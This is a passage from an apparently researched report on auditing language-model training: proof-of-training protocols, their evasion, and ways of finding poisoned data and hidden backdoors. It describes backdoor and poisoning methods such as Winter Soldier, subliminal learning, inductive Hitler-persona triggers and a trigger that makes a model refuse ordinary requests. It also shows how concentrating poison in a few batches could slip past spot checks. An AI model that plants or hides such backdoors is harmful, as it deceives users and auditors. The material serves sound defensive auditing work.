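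The developer can still choose *r* from about 4.3 billion values, although it would have to train a model with each one to learn its effect. Zingg and colleagues suggest a variant that removes this choice. The developer would publish the dataset's hash on a public, timestamped ledger and then take the randomness from a public beacon, a service that issues random numbers nobody can predict. These numbers would determine which documents the developer uses and in what order. Users would still need a way to check whether the developer had used those documents in that order.

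The memory test relies on the fact that a model briefly overfits to whatever it has just read. Choi and colleagues measure this for each document:

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the document

"Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data" describes a test on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint saved every 1,000 steps. The model's memorisation of each block of text peaked at the checkpoint straight after that block, then faded. Published checkpoints of the Pythia models showed the same pattern, more clearly in larger models. A verifier can therefore sample 1% of the documents in every block, measure the loss at nearby checkpoints, and check that memorisation peaks straight after the block. The paper estimates that this takes 1.3% of the compute used in the original training, assuming that running a model takes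 a third as much compute as training it. The verifier then repeats the training only for blocks that look suspicious.

A similar calculation gives an upper limit on how much of the declared text the trainer could have skipped. It starts from the tenth of the held-out documents whose memorisation rose least over the block. Documents the model trained on should rarely show so small a rise. If 2% of the sampled documents do, the trainer skipped at most about 2% ÷ 10%, or a fifth, of the block. In the GPT-2 tests, this estimate distinguished honest training from training that skipped as little as 5%.

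| Attack | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|
| Joining checkpoints from two different runs | A jump in the weights, and no memory of the blocks before the join |
| Inventing checkpoints by averaging two real ones | No memorisation peak where the declared data should produce one |
| Skipping some of the declared data | Too many documents that the model remembers no better than held-out text |
| Adding undeclared data | Normal memorisation, and unusually large changes in the weights if the addition is big enough |

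The protocol is weakest at detecting undeclared data, the main concern for someone looking for a planted bias. The verifier can't test the model's memory of documents the verifier doesn't know about. In the experiments, the weights moved noticeably further when the team secretly added 50% more text of the same kind to a block, or 5% more of a different kind (computer code). A block contained about 490 million tokens, so 5% was roughly 25 million. The 250 documents used to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments totaled 420,000 tokens, less than 0.1% of a block.

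Choi and colleagues say their method can't detect inserted backdoors. It also can't detect small direct edits to the weights, and a trainer might disguise a large change by using a smaller step size than it reported. Choi and colleagues describe the protocol as an opening proposal and do not claim that it is provably secure.

The verifier also has to see the data, weights and code, which many developers would refuse to hand over. Choi and colleagues suggest giving the verifier only hashes in advance and supplying the full files on a secure cluster during the check. The seed rule needs a dataset that exists before training starts, although it can accommodate data that arrive in large batches. It doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates that data during training.

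### Replaying a run exactly

If all machines rounded the same way, a verifier would not need to allow for honest error. One altered document would change the result, and the verifier could just compare hashes. Zingg and colleagues call this approach verifiable training. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn wrote a library for it called RepOps. RepOps adds numbers in one fixed order on every type of chip and rounds twice in every multiply-and-add. It replaces the tiniest numbers with zero everywhere, because Apple's chips do so anyway. It also computes each random number directly from the seed and a position, so splitting the work differently doesn't change the numbers. The order of the training text depends only on the seed and the list of files.

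The team used RepOps to train OPEN-1B, a base model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. Training took 80,957 steps and 29.5 days on 48 Nvidia H100 chips. At every step, the software hashed the batch of text, the weights, the gradients and the optimiser state (the running averages of past gradients kept for each weight). The team published the dataset, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. An auditor repeats in sequence the computations that the 48 chips did in parallel, then compares the resulting hash with the published one. A single mismatch shows that the record is wrong. The auditor can run this check on a consumer Nvidia card, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor.

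Few people could check the whole run alone. One of the training machines, with eight H100 chips, processed 40,000 tokens a second while hashing. At that speed per chip, an auditor with one H100 would need about two and a half years for the full run, or a little over a day for the average stretch between published checkpoints. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many independent auditors to certify different steps. The auditors would need to coordinate, because if 810 volunteers each picked one of the roughly 810 stretches at random, about 300 stretches would go unchecked.

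Exactness also slows the trainer down. On the full cluster, RepOps ran about five times slower than optimised PyTorch, the standard training software, and hashing accounted for about a fifth of the running time. The team had only enough computing for a tenth of the text that Ai2 used for its comparable OLMo 2 1B, and OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for Ai2's model. If the same slowdown applied to Olmo 3, its 47 days of base-model training would become nearly eight months. Zingg and colleagues judge that the approach is not yet efficient enough for frontier models and requires too much computing from the verifier.

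Replaying every step gives the strongest available evidence that the weights came from the declared data, assuming the replay software is sound. The paper describes RepOps as proprietary, so an auditor who distrusts Gensyn would want an independent program that computes the same hashes.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. A trainer would first commit to the data and weights by publishing something like their hashes. It would then translate each training step into equations and generate a proof that the committed data and weights satisfy them. The verifier checks the proof with far less work than the training took. To cheat, someone would have to break the cryptography or exploit a mistake in the translation. The trainer could keep the data secret, and nobody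 would have to trust an auditor or a chip maker.

The obstacle is the time needed to produce the proofs. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew only with the number of weights, proving one step of OPEN-1B would take up to 161 seconds, compared with 28 seconds for a step of the already slowed-down training. Proving the whole run would take up to five months. The real time would probably be much longer, because the proof has to cover every arithmetic operation and each step of OPEN-1B processed millions of tokens.

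Liu and Sharma add that existing systems work only for particular model designs or training methods. A 2026 proposal for frontier models relies on dedicated hardware, and they describe it as a formal sketch. Zingg and colleagues also think zero-knowledge proofs of training require too much computation to be practical.

Even an efficient proof would show users only that the weights came from whatever dataset the developer committed to. If the dataset stays secret, users learn nothing about what is in it.

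### Training inside secure hardware

Some chips contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change. Attested training runs the relevant parts of the training program there. Zingg and colleagues describe how it works:

1. When the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of the loaded code and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
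2. The training code computes hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces, and these go into a signed report.
3. The user checks the signatures against the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the hashes with the published code, data and checkpoints.

If a developer changes the code or adds a dataset, the report won't match the published files, and nobody has to repeat the training to find this out. However, users have to trust the chip maker instead of the developer, and trust that nobody can break into the protected area, for example through a side channel (information leaked through something like timing or power use).

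This may be a good exchange for a company worried about commercial bias, since a chip maker has little reason to care which database a model recommends. It is less attractive to a government that fears a foreign state's influence over both the developer and the chip maker.

The public gets the full benefit only with open models, because the comparison requires the published data, code and weights. So far, researchers have shown attested training only for fine-tuning and for training small models, mainly because of hardware limits. Zingg and colleagues think these limits may soon disappear, because Nvidia has added protected areas to its graphics chips. Cai and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 3% on secure hardware when answering users' requests, which is much less demanding than training a large model on a thousand chips.

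### Checking every step as it happens

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, are concerned with a malicious insider, and propose that a supervisor check a colleague's work while training is still under way. Their protocol, Proof-of-Training-Steps, saves time by recomputing only the last layers of the network:

1. The trainer performs one step and reports the batch of text, the settings and the new weights.
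2. The auditor starts from the same previous weights, runs the reported batch through the network, and calculates the update for the last layers alone.
3. The auditor rejects the step if these layers differ from the trainer's by more than a threshold, which comes from the variation between honest runs.

Ignoring the early layers doesn't affect the gradient of the later ones within a single step, so an honest trainer's result should match apart from rounding. If the trainer secretly used a different batch, the last layers should differ. The audit took as little as a third of the time of a full training step. Checking several steps at once worked worse, because the auditor's unchanged early layers no longer matched the trainer's.

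The team tested this on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, which they fine-tuned with poisoned examples. One backdoor made a model refuse ordinary requests when a trigger was present. Poisoning a tenth of a batch made Meta's Llama 3.2 refuse 56% of such requests, with wide variation between runs. For most models, checking the last layer alone detected poisoning at that level. For Llama 3.2, that layer shifted clearly only when half the batch was poisoned, so checking it alone, the least demanding option, missed an attack that already worked. Checking a few more layers fixed this. The auditor also detected one to three extra poisoned steps that the trainer slipped in between checks.

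The protocol works only if both sides use identical hardware, and Seddik and colleagues have not tried it on pre-training, where the poison is much more dilute. Each of OPEN-1B's main batches contained 1,152 passages, so one poisoned document would make up less than 0.1% of its batch, more than a hundred times below the lowest level in these tests. The protocol also detects only a mismatch between the declared batch and the real one, so a trainer who declares the poisoned batch passes.

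### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma aim to make verification cheap for both sides, partly because so many machine-learning papers report results that nobody has the computing power to reproduce. Their system, Witnesses, runs a recording program alongside the training, on the trainer's own machines. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimiser state, and hashes of the batch of text.
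2. After the step, it records the new fingerprint and the new hash of the optimiser state.
3. It then uses a secret-keyed hash of the record so far to decide at random whether to check the step.
4. If so, it restores the earlier state, performs the declared update itself and compares the results.
5. It signs the record and links it to the previous one, with a fresh key for every step.

The trainer commits to the result of each step before learning whether the program will check that step, so it can't cheat only on unchecked steps. Each run also gets a single registered attempt, and abandoning it counts as a failure. Otherwise, a cheater could repeat the training until the program happened to skip all the altered steps.

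The verifier receives the record, the starting state and the finished model. It checks the signatures and confirms that each step starts from the weights and optimiser state the previous one produced, that the finished model matches a recorded fingerprint, and that the random checks were run and passed. It does no training, and one processor core can process the whole record without storing it.

Saving a full copy of the weights at every step would be far too slow. The fingerprint is much smaller:

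fingerprint = W × Q

*W* is one of the model's weight matrices and *Q* is a fixed, narrow matrix derived from random numbers. If a row of *W* has 1,000 weights and *Q* has 10 columns, the fingerprint stores 10 numbers for that row. Someone could change the row without changing those 10 numbers, but only by altering at least 11 of the weights in a precisely balanced way. Adding columns to *Q* makes this harder.

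The record also contains hashes of every run of consecutive tokens of a chosen length. Someone who has a particular text can use these to verify that the trainer used it or that it was absent. They could check for a specific propaganda article this way, but a reworded version would have different hashes.

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. When the program checked 1% of steps, training the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long, far less than the fivefold slowdown of exact replay, and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. However, the measurements come from short runs of 100 million tokens, and the system performs best when several chips share a model and already spend time exchanging results.

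In a further experiment, the researchers tried to cheat by changing how a model with 100 million weights answered on chosen passages, while keeping its fingerprint and its other behaviour the same. The fingerprint revealed the changes in every altered model they report.

The weak point is the recording program, because it runs on machines that the trainer controls. The security proofs assume that it runs in a virtual machine that produces cryptographic evidence of correct execution. For speed, the practical version instead uses an obfuscated program, whose code is deliberately scrambled to make it hard to understand or alter. Liu and Sharma explicitly assume that the trainer can't imitate this program, extract its code, or modify it without invalidating the record. A trainer who managed to do so could sign a record of training that never took place.

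They also assume that the cheater has only an ordinary user's control over the computer, but a developer that owns the machines has more. Part of the recording program runs in the same environment as the trainer's own code, and they call their protection of that part "best-effort". The system therefore protects better against a careless researcher or an insider with limited permissions than against a determined developer.

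The system also fixes the training code. It seals the update program, limits its size so that nobody can hide a dataset inside it, and publishes a hash. A developer who releases only the weights doesn't have to show the verifier this code. If the code gave extra weight to articles praising one company, the checks would still succeed, because every step would match the declared program.

### What a 1% spot check catches

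Several of these methods depend on replaying a random sample of steps, so their strength comes down to a simple calculation. If the verifier, or a program acting for it, replays a share *q* of the steps, each altered step escapes with probability 1 − *q*. The chance of catching at least one of *k* altered steps is:

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − q)^k

With *q* at 1%, a cheater who alters 250 steps has a 0.99^250, or about 8%, chance of escaping detection, so they are caught about 92% of the time. A cheater who alters only one step is caught 1% of the time.

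| Altered steps | 1% replayed | 5% replayed | 10% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | 99% |
| 250 | 92% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If someone scattered 250 undeclared documents at random over a run as long as OPEN-1B's, nearly every document would land in a different step, and a check of 1% of the steps would probably catch at least one. But a trainer who controls the run could put them all in a single step. The 420,000 tokens that Souly and colleagues used would fit into 103 of the 1,152 passages in one main batch, and a 1% check would miss that step 99 times out of 100.

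Such a concentrated attack might not work as well, because packing more poison into each batch and later training on clean data both made backdoors less effective in Souly and colleagues' tests. The trainer could compensate with more poison. Ten fully poisoned batches would hold 47 million tokens, over 100 times as much as Souly and colleagues used, and a 1% check would still miss them all about nine times out of ten. Such unusual batches might show up in the training loss record, if the trainer reported it honestly. No one has tested how well this kind of attack would work.

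When only a few steps have been altered, replaying more steps raises the chance of detection only in proportion to the added computation. To have a 92% chance of catching a single altered step, the verifier would have to replay 92% of the run.

The formula also assumes that replaying an altered step always exposes it. In Witnesses, this should hold when the trainer used undeclared text, because the text changes the optimiser state and the program compares all of it. The worst case in Liu and Sharma's proof is a trainer who edits the weights directly, in the balanced way that leaves the fingerprint unchanged, and doesn't touch the optimiser state. The program's only remaining test compares a single randomly chosen weight. If the edit affected 1% of the weights, the chance of catching that step would be 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000. Liu and Sharma tried and failed to make a useful edit of this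 kind, but the mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the spot-check formula suggests.

### When the declared data are poisoned

A trainer who declares a poisoned dataset and trains on it honestly passes all of these checks. OPEN-1B, the most thoroughly auditable model of its size, could have this problem. Donaghy and colleagues assembled its 450 billion tokens from four public collections, two of which are large sets of web pages. They relied mostly on the filters the collections' developers had applied, and added three that removed web pages with low educational scores, code files that were too large or had restrictive licences, and empty documents. If somebody had planted a backdoor through comments on web pages, or the data contained a slant that nobody planted, an exact replay would reproduce it and every hash would match.

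Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their audit does not remove biases, but argue that it lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present. The audit establishes which text the model learned from and rules out a hidden extra dataset, but the auditor would still have to search 450 billion tokens to find the biases in that text.

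## Examining the training data, published or undisclosed

Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so people who inspect published training data use software to search, trace or filter the text, then read a small part of the results. When the data are undisclosed, outsiders have to infer the training data from the model itself.

### Searching for a known phrase

An inspector who suspects that the data contains a particular phrase, such as a slogan or a trigger, can search for it. Scanning the whole collection for every query would be slow, so search tools first build an index called a suffix array. It lists every position in the collection, sorted by the text that begins there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. For a collection of 4.6 trillion tokens, this takes about 42 steps.

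OLMoTrace, a public tool from Ai2, uses an index of this kind to trace a model's answers to its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it searches the 3.2 billion documents behind an OLMo 2 model with 32 billion weights:

1. It finds the longest runs of tokens in the answer that also occur word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the most distinctive runs, judged by how rare their tokens are. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23.
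3. It fetches up to ten documents containing each run.
4. It merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the question and answer.

A trace takes about 4.5 seconds on average on one machine without graphics chips. In the team's examples, the tool found web pages containing a sentence a model had written about Seattle's Space Needle, and fan fiction containing a seemingly original phrase from a model's story. A user who gets a suspiciously flattering answer about a company could trace the answer's wording the same way.

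Liu and colleagues warn that a match with a training document doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The model may have learned the claim from many other pages that word it differently. Small changes also defeat word-for-word matching. In tests on computer code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables broke the matches into fragments that many documents share. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a rival tool at ranking the true source highly.

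If an index covers the complete training data and an exact search for a phrase returns nothing, the phrase was not in the data. But the inspector has to know which phrase to search for. Waight and colleagues could find documents that echoed Chinese state media because they had the original news texts for comparison. Someone looking for an unknown trigger has no such reference, and a planted opinion can be worded in many ways.

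### Estimating which documents moved an answer

Influence estimates try to measure cause, and they don't depend on shared wording. The simplest version follows from the rule for updating weights. If the model takes one training step on a document, the loss on a given answer changes by approximately:

change in loss ≈ −η × (gradient of the answer · gradient of the document)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If they point in similar directions, learning from the document lowers the loss on the answer, making the answer more likely. The classic method, influence functions, also corrects for how much changing the weights would raise the loss on the rest of the training data.

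Influence functions are hard to apply to a full pre-training corpus because they need a gradient for every document. A gradient contains one number per weight, so storing the gradients of 3.2 billion documents for a model with 32 billion weights would take about 10^20 numbers. Recomputing them would take roughly as much computation as pre-training. Liu and colleagues say that influence functions work on a small scale but are intractable for trillions of tokens. An inspector could use ordinary search to pick a few thousand candidates and score only those, but would miss any influential document that the search did not find. The scores are also approximate, because they are usually computed from the finished weights, while each document affected the weights at an earlier point in training.

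### Filtering without knowing what to look for

Filters can flag bad documents without being given a specific phrase to search for. A classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each document a score. A language model can read each document and follow written instructions about what to flag. A word-frequency filter compares how often words appear in the data and in a trusted reference, so an invented trigger word stands out.

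In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested filters on fine-tuning data. When the poison contained a nonsense trigger word, a word-frequency filter and a language-model judge each caught all of it without being told what the attack was. But the judge also flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, and the word-frequency filter flagged 3.6%. Those rates are tolerable for a dataset of 52,000 examples. In a collection of 260 million documents, the judge's rate would produce about 20 million false alarms.

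If, as Choi and colleagues assume, running a model takes a third of the compute of training it, screening a whole dataset with a judge as large as the model being trained would also add about a third to the compute used for training. Developers can use much smaller judges, but these are presumably easier to fool.

### Finding 250 documents among 260 million

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents in up to 260 billion tokens of text. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per document, that is a collection of 260 million documents. Suppose an inspector reads documents at random. The chance that a sample of *n* contains no poison is:

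P(none) = (1 − 250 ÷ 260,000,000)^n

A sample would have to contain about 3.1 million documents to have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document. One person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 86 years of full-time work to get through it, and would also have to recognise the poisoned document on sight. For a collection the size of Olmo 3's, the sample would have to contain about 71 million documents.

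A smaller sample is little help in detecting poison this rare. Someone who finds nothing wrong in 10,000 random documents can be 95% confident that bad documents make up less than about 0.03% of the collection, but that could still be about 78,000 documents. Sampling is far better at measuring common features, such as the share of pages in each language or the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning articles, so it is a reasonable way to find unintended skew.

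A good filter does much better. The table assumes that it catches 90% of the poisoned documents, with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Stage | Poisoned documents | Clean documents |
|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 250 | 259,999,750 |
| Flagged by one filter | 225 | About 260,000 |
| Flagged by a second, independent filter as well | About 203 | About 260 |

After one filter, about one flagged document in 1,150 is poisoned. If a second filter's errors are independent of the first's, nearly half of the documents flagged by both are poisoned, and one person could read them all in a few days. But filters built from similar examples make similar mistakes, so the second would probably repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

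Deleting all the flagged documents would be easier for the developer than reading them. It would remove only 0.1% of the collection and leave 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that were too few to poison a model in Souly and colleagues' tests. An attacker who expected this could plant ten times as many. Deletion could also remove more of some groups' writing than others', as C4's blocklist did. Still, the filter can be quite useful for making a dataset cleaner, even though it can't prove that the dataset is clean.

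All these figures depend on the assumption that a poisoned document looks different from a clean one. Three lines of research suggest that it may not, or that the planted behaviour may not appear in any document.

### A response that no document contains

Each poisoned document in Souly and colleagues' study contained the behaviour it taught, with the trigger followed by gibberish. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models a particular response to a prompt without including that pair anywhere in the training data. They wanted to protect datasets by letting owners prove that somebody had trained on them.

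Researchers generated a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of one to ten random tokens. They computed the gradient that training on this pair would produce, then used an optimisation program to write 64 passages whose combined gradient pointed in nearly the same direction. This reverses influence estimation by starting from a chosen response and constructing documents that would push a model towards it. They scattered copies of the passages through the training text of new models with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights, where the copies made up about 0.003% of the tokens.

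Because the response is random, the chance of a coincidental match can be calculated. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a random token has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being among an unrelated model's 20 most likely continuations. For all five tokens of a response, the chance is about 1 in 10^17. With four such secrets, the p-value for the largest model was 10^-55. Its benchmark scores were no worse than a clean model's, and further training on a billion clean tokens did not remove the secrets. The smallest model learned much less, with only 20% of the secret tokens in its top 20.

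The number of poisoned tokens again mattered more than their share of the training text. Doubling the text while halving the proportion of poison did not change the result. Bouaziz and colleagues estimated that the poisoning needs around 120,000 tokens to work.

This attack has obvious weaknesses. The passages are incoherent, and an off-the-shelf classifier rated all of them as low quality. The secrets were meaningless, so the experiment doesn't show that the method could plant an opinion about a company. The example printed in the paper also repeats short pieces of the secret sequence, so the data contained fragments of the exchange, though not the complete exchange. An inspector who already knew the secret could have searched for those fragments but wouldn't have needed to. Bouaziz and colleagues think more natural-looking poison is possible and leave it to future work.

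### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which a model trained on another model's text can pick up a trait that the text never mentions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A hidden instruction tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a program discards every reply containing anything else. A "student" model is fine-tuned on the remaining lists. Although an inspector who read every example would see only numbers, the student names cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

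Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also depended on context. In one set-up, a student model chose the wolf 50.4% of the time when the test used the same standard instruction as its training, but 12.9% of the time without that instruction. An untrained model chose it 8.9% of the time. They call subliminal learning a fragile artefact and an unstable channel for passing on behaviour.

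In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that subliminal learning can occur when all the weights are trained, and between models that have little in common. They used small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families, tried many training settings, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and by how much in those cases.

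| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Bias therefore does transfer between unrelated models, but usually weakly. The numbers contain a visible trace of it in how often each one appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random draws that matched only how often it used each number, the draws kept 40–92% of the effect in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. To notice the skew, an inspector would need matching output from an unbiased copy of the teacher, and even then the numbers would not show that the bias concerned an animal.

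The trait can also outlast several rounds of training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on number lists the owl-preferring model had produced, and repeated this for ten generations. The share of answers mentioning owls fell from 100% in the teacher to 55.6% in the first student and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. These rates come from three chains of models, two of which the team picked because their teachers produced plenty of usable lists. As in Nief and colleagues' tests, the models stopped showing the preference when the standard instruction was removed.

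Draganov and colleagues adapted the idea to plant favourable views of a person, country or religion through ordinary-looking instruction data. None of the main filters they tried flagged more than 6% of this poisoned data, about the same share as in clean data. The filters included a language-model judge given a full description of the attack and its target. The researchers did not formally test whether human readers would do better.

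It is unclear how much of this carries over to pre-training. In these experiments, researchers took an already trained model and fine-tuned it, usually on data that came entirely from a biased source. Draganov and colleagues found that the effect, unlike Souly and colleagues' backdoors, depended on the poisoned share of the data. It should therefore weaken when a biased model's output is a small part of a huge dataset. The risk is probably greater in post-training, where one model may write most of the examples.

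### Triggers that follow from harmless facts

A model can also learn something that no single document states. In an experiment from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances from known cities to real cities identified only by invented names, such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the renamed city, and there were about 5,000 examples per name. Afterwards, the model could often say that City 50337 was Paris, or what people eat there, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. The researchers stress that the ability is unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

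An inductive backdoor uses the same ability to create a trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) describes a dataset from an earlier study that mixes 90 questions with 3,000 ordinary examples. The answers to the 90 questions fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer, and the questions all ask for the same unusual answer format. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on this data behaves normally until a user asks for that format. It then gives its name as Hitler in about 31% of replies and answers unrelated questions in a harmful or hostile way about 11% of the time. Each of the 90 answers is harmless on its own, so a reader who judged the documents one at a time would have no reason to remove any.

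The examples are easier to spot as a set. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, a word-frequency filter and a language-model judge both caught all 90 with almost no false alarms when given knowledge of the attack. On a similar dataset about Israeli dishes, the judge succeeded but the word-frequency filter found nothing. An inspector who didn't know about the attack would have to notice that 90 answers scattered through the data describe one man. In a pre-training collection, those answers would be spread among hundreds of millions of documents.

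Inductive backdoors may also need their own detectors. According to *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), a detector that picked up an internal pattern common to several other types of backdoor missed the inductive ones, which seemed tied to one narrow subject.

A model can sometimes learn a trigger that nobody chose. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful advice in their standard tests, but when they mentioned a fishing trip in a question about boredom, 8.7% of the answers were harmful. A careful reader of the training data could find the poisonous recipes, but probably would not predict that a remark about fishing would set off bad behaviour on other subjects.

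### Testing whether a text was in undisclosed data

The data summaries required by EU and Californian law list broad sources, so they can't show whether a developer trained on a particular article. Membership inference tests for this using the model's behaviour. In the basic test, the tester concludes that a text was in the training data if the model's average loss on it is below a threshold. A higher threshold correctly identifies more training texts but also wrongly flags more texts that weren't in the data. Researchers therefore report the share of training texts that a test identifies at a fixed false positive rate, often 5%. They also report the AUROC, which is the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen training text as more likely to be in the data than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

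Testing whether a model was trained on a given text has worked poorly on large pre-trained models. Each document is a tiny part of the training data, and the model may see it only once, so it leaves little trace. A low loss can also mean only that the text was easy to predict. The web contains many near copies too, so a model can know a text well without having trained on that version. Bouaziz and colleagues ran an established test, Min-K% Prob, on 1,000 passages that their largest model had trained on. The p-value was 0.025, which is far from conclusive for a thousand documents.

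Newer methods correct for predictability. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, subtract a share of the model's entropy, which measures how uncertain it was about the next token:

score = average of (−log p − λ × entropy)

The average includes only the first appearance of each token in the text, because repeated tokens are easy to predict anyway. λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the model gives the actual next token a probability of 1/2 in two different places, so the loss is 0.69 both times. In the first place, the remaining probability goes to a single alternative, and the entropy is also 0.69. In the second, it is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, and the entropy is 4.15. With λ = 1, the scores are 0 and about −3.5. The second case is better evidence that the model was trained on the text, since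 the model strongly favoured the right token where it had no other good guess.

In tests on models with 2.7 to 20 billion parameters, the method raised the average AUROC by up to 3.5% over earlier methods, and the share of training-set members detected at a 5% false positive rate by up to 5.1%. These gains are modest, and the method requires token probabilities, which many closed services don't provide.

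A 5% false positive rate is high for an audit. If a journalist tests 1,000 propaganda articles, ten of which were in the training data, and the test catches 30% of those ten, it would flag three of them and about 50 of the others. The 5% is itself uncertain, because measuring it requires similar texts that were definitely not in the data. For a closed model, the safest choice is text written after the data collection ended, but newer text also differs in subject and vocabulary.

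Kuditipudi and colleagues' ancestry test relies on the random order of the training data, and Bouaziz and colleagues draw their secrets at random, so both methods let the tester calculate the false positive rate without a sample of outside texts. A publisher could plant such a secret in its archive before releasing it, then check later models for the secret. This wouldn't help with articles that are already online, and a developer's filters might remove the odd passages containing the secret but leave the rest of the archive in the training data.

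A test may indicate that a text was not in the training data even when it was, because one occurrence among trillions of tokens may have no measurable effect on the model. The tester also needs a candidate text, so the test cannot be used to search for unknown poisoned documents.

### Getting a model to repeat its training text

Extraction provides stronger evidence. A tester gives the model the start of a passage and checks whether it continues word for word. If guessing each token were like picking one of 20 at random, the chance of reproducing 50 tokens by luck would be about 1 in 10^65. Ordinary phrases are far easier to guess, so testers have to choose distinctive passages. A tester with no particular passage in mind can let the model write freely, then search the web for matches.

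The Atlantic Council researchers used extraction to recover an RT article from Llama 3.1 405B, but they recovered none of the archived pages from another Russian operation. The model may have seen those pages too rarely to memorise them, or not at all, and extraction can't distinguish between the two.

Models memorise more when they are larger and see a passage repeatedly, so extraction is more likely to recover text that developers failed to deduplicate. Developers also try to stop their models from repeating training text, for example by blocking output that matches it. Bouaziz and colleagues point out that someone could use such measures to hide that they trained on a marked dataset, which is one reason they kept their secrets out of the data. When extraction fails on a closed service, a user can't tell whether the model never learned the passage or a filter blocked it.

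### Querying data without seeing it

An outside evaluator could avoid all this guesswork by examining the data with the developer's cooperation. Developers worry about privacy, trade secrets and security, so the evaluator would have to get answers without getting the text. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a trial of this with EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind Pythia. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, supplied the system:

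1. The evaluator receives mock data with the same structure as the real data but invented contents.
2. The evaluator writes an analysis program and tests it on the mock data.
3. The data owner reviews the program and approves it or asks for changes.
4. The program runs on the real data, on the owner's machines.
5. The owner inspects the results and releases a summary.

The trial covered more than 200,000 documents, mostly web pages, with some sensitive biology texts from the UK's AI safety institute. The evaluator searched these for three common biological agents, used as harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, with a standard keyword method that gives more weight to rarer words. The search flagged about 60 documents.

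| Search term | Share of flagged documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV" | 11% | 60% |
| "influenza" | 21% | 57% |

The search worked best for the term with the fewest spelling variants. Many of the documents it missed described products and laboratory reagents. OpenMined says the search was meant only to show whether the dataset contained any such material, and that better search methods would find more. An evaluator could check for bias in the same way, for example by counting articles from each state broadcaster or measuring how much African American Language a filter removes. Such checks would require only totals, which a developer might be willing to release.

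The trial was small, and EleutherAI had every reason to cooperate. A less willing developer could reject awkward queries, and would learn from the approved ones what the evaluator suspected. It could then run those queries on a cleaned copy of the data. How to assure the evaluator that the program ran as written on the promised dataset is an open problem, according to OpenMined. A hash of the dataset in a signed training record would help if a replay or secure hardware had tied the record to the weights. The evaluator could then trust the count, but a search that finds 57% of the relevant documents could return zero even if some existed.

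## Searching the weights for hidden triggers

Most downloadable models come without their training data, but a user who has the weights can search those instead, because they encode any backdoor that survived post-training. Testers want to know whether the model has a backdoor and, if so, what triggers it. They can only suspect a backdoor until they recover its trigger, which anyone can then type in to see what the model does.

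Researchers cannot try every possible trigger because there are too many, so they have looked for clues that narrow the search, such as text the model has memorised or differences from a model they trust.

### Microsoft's scanner

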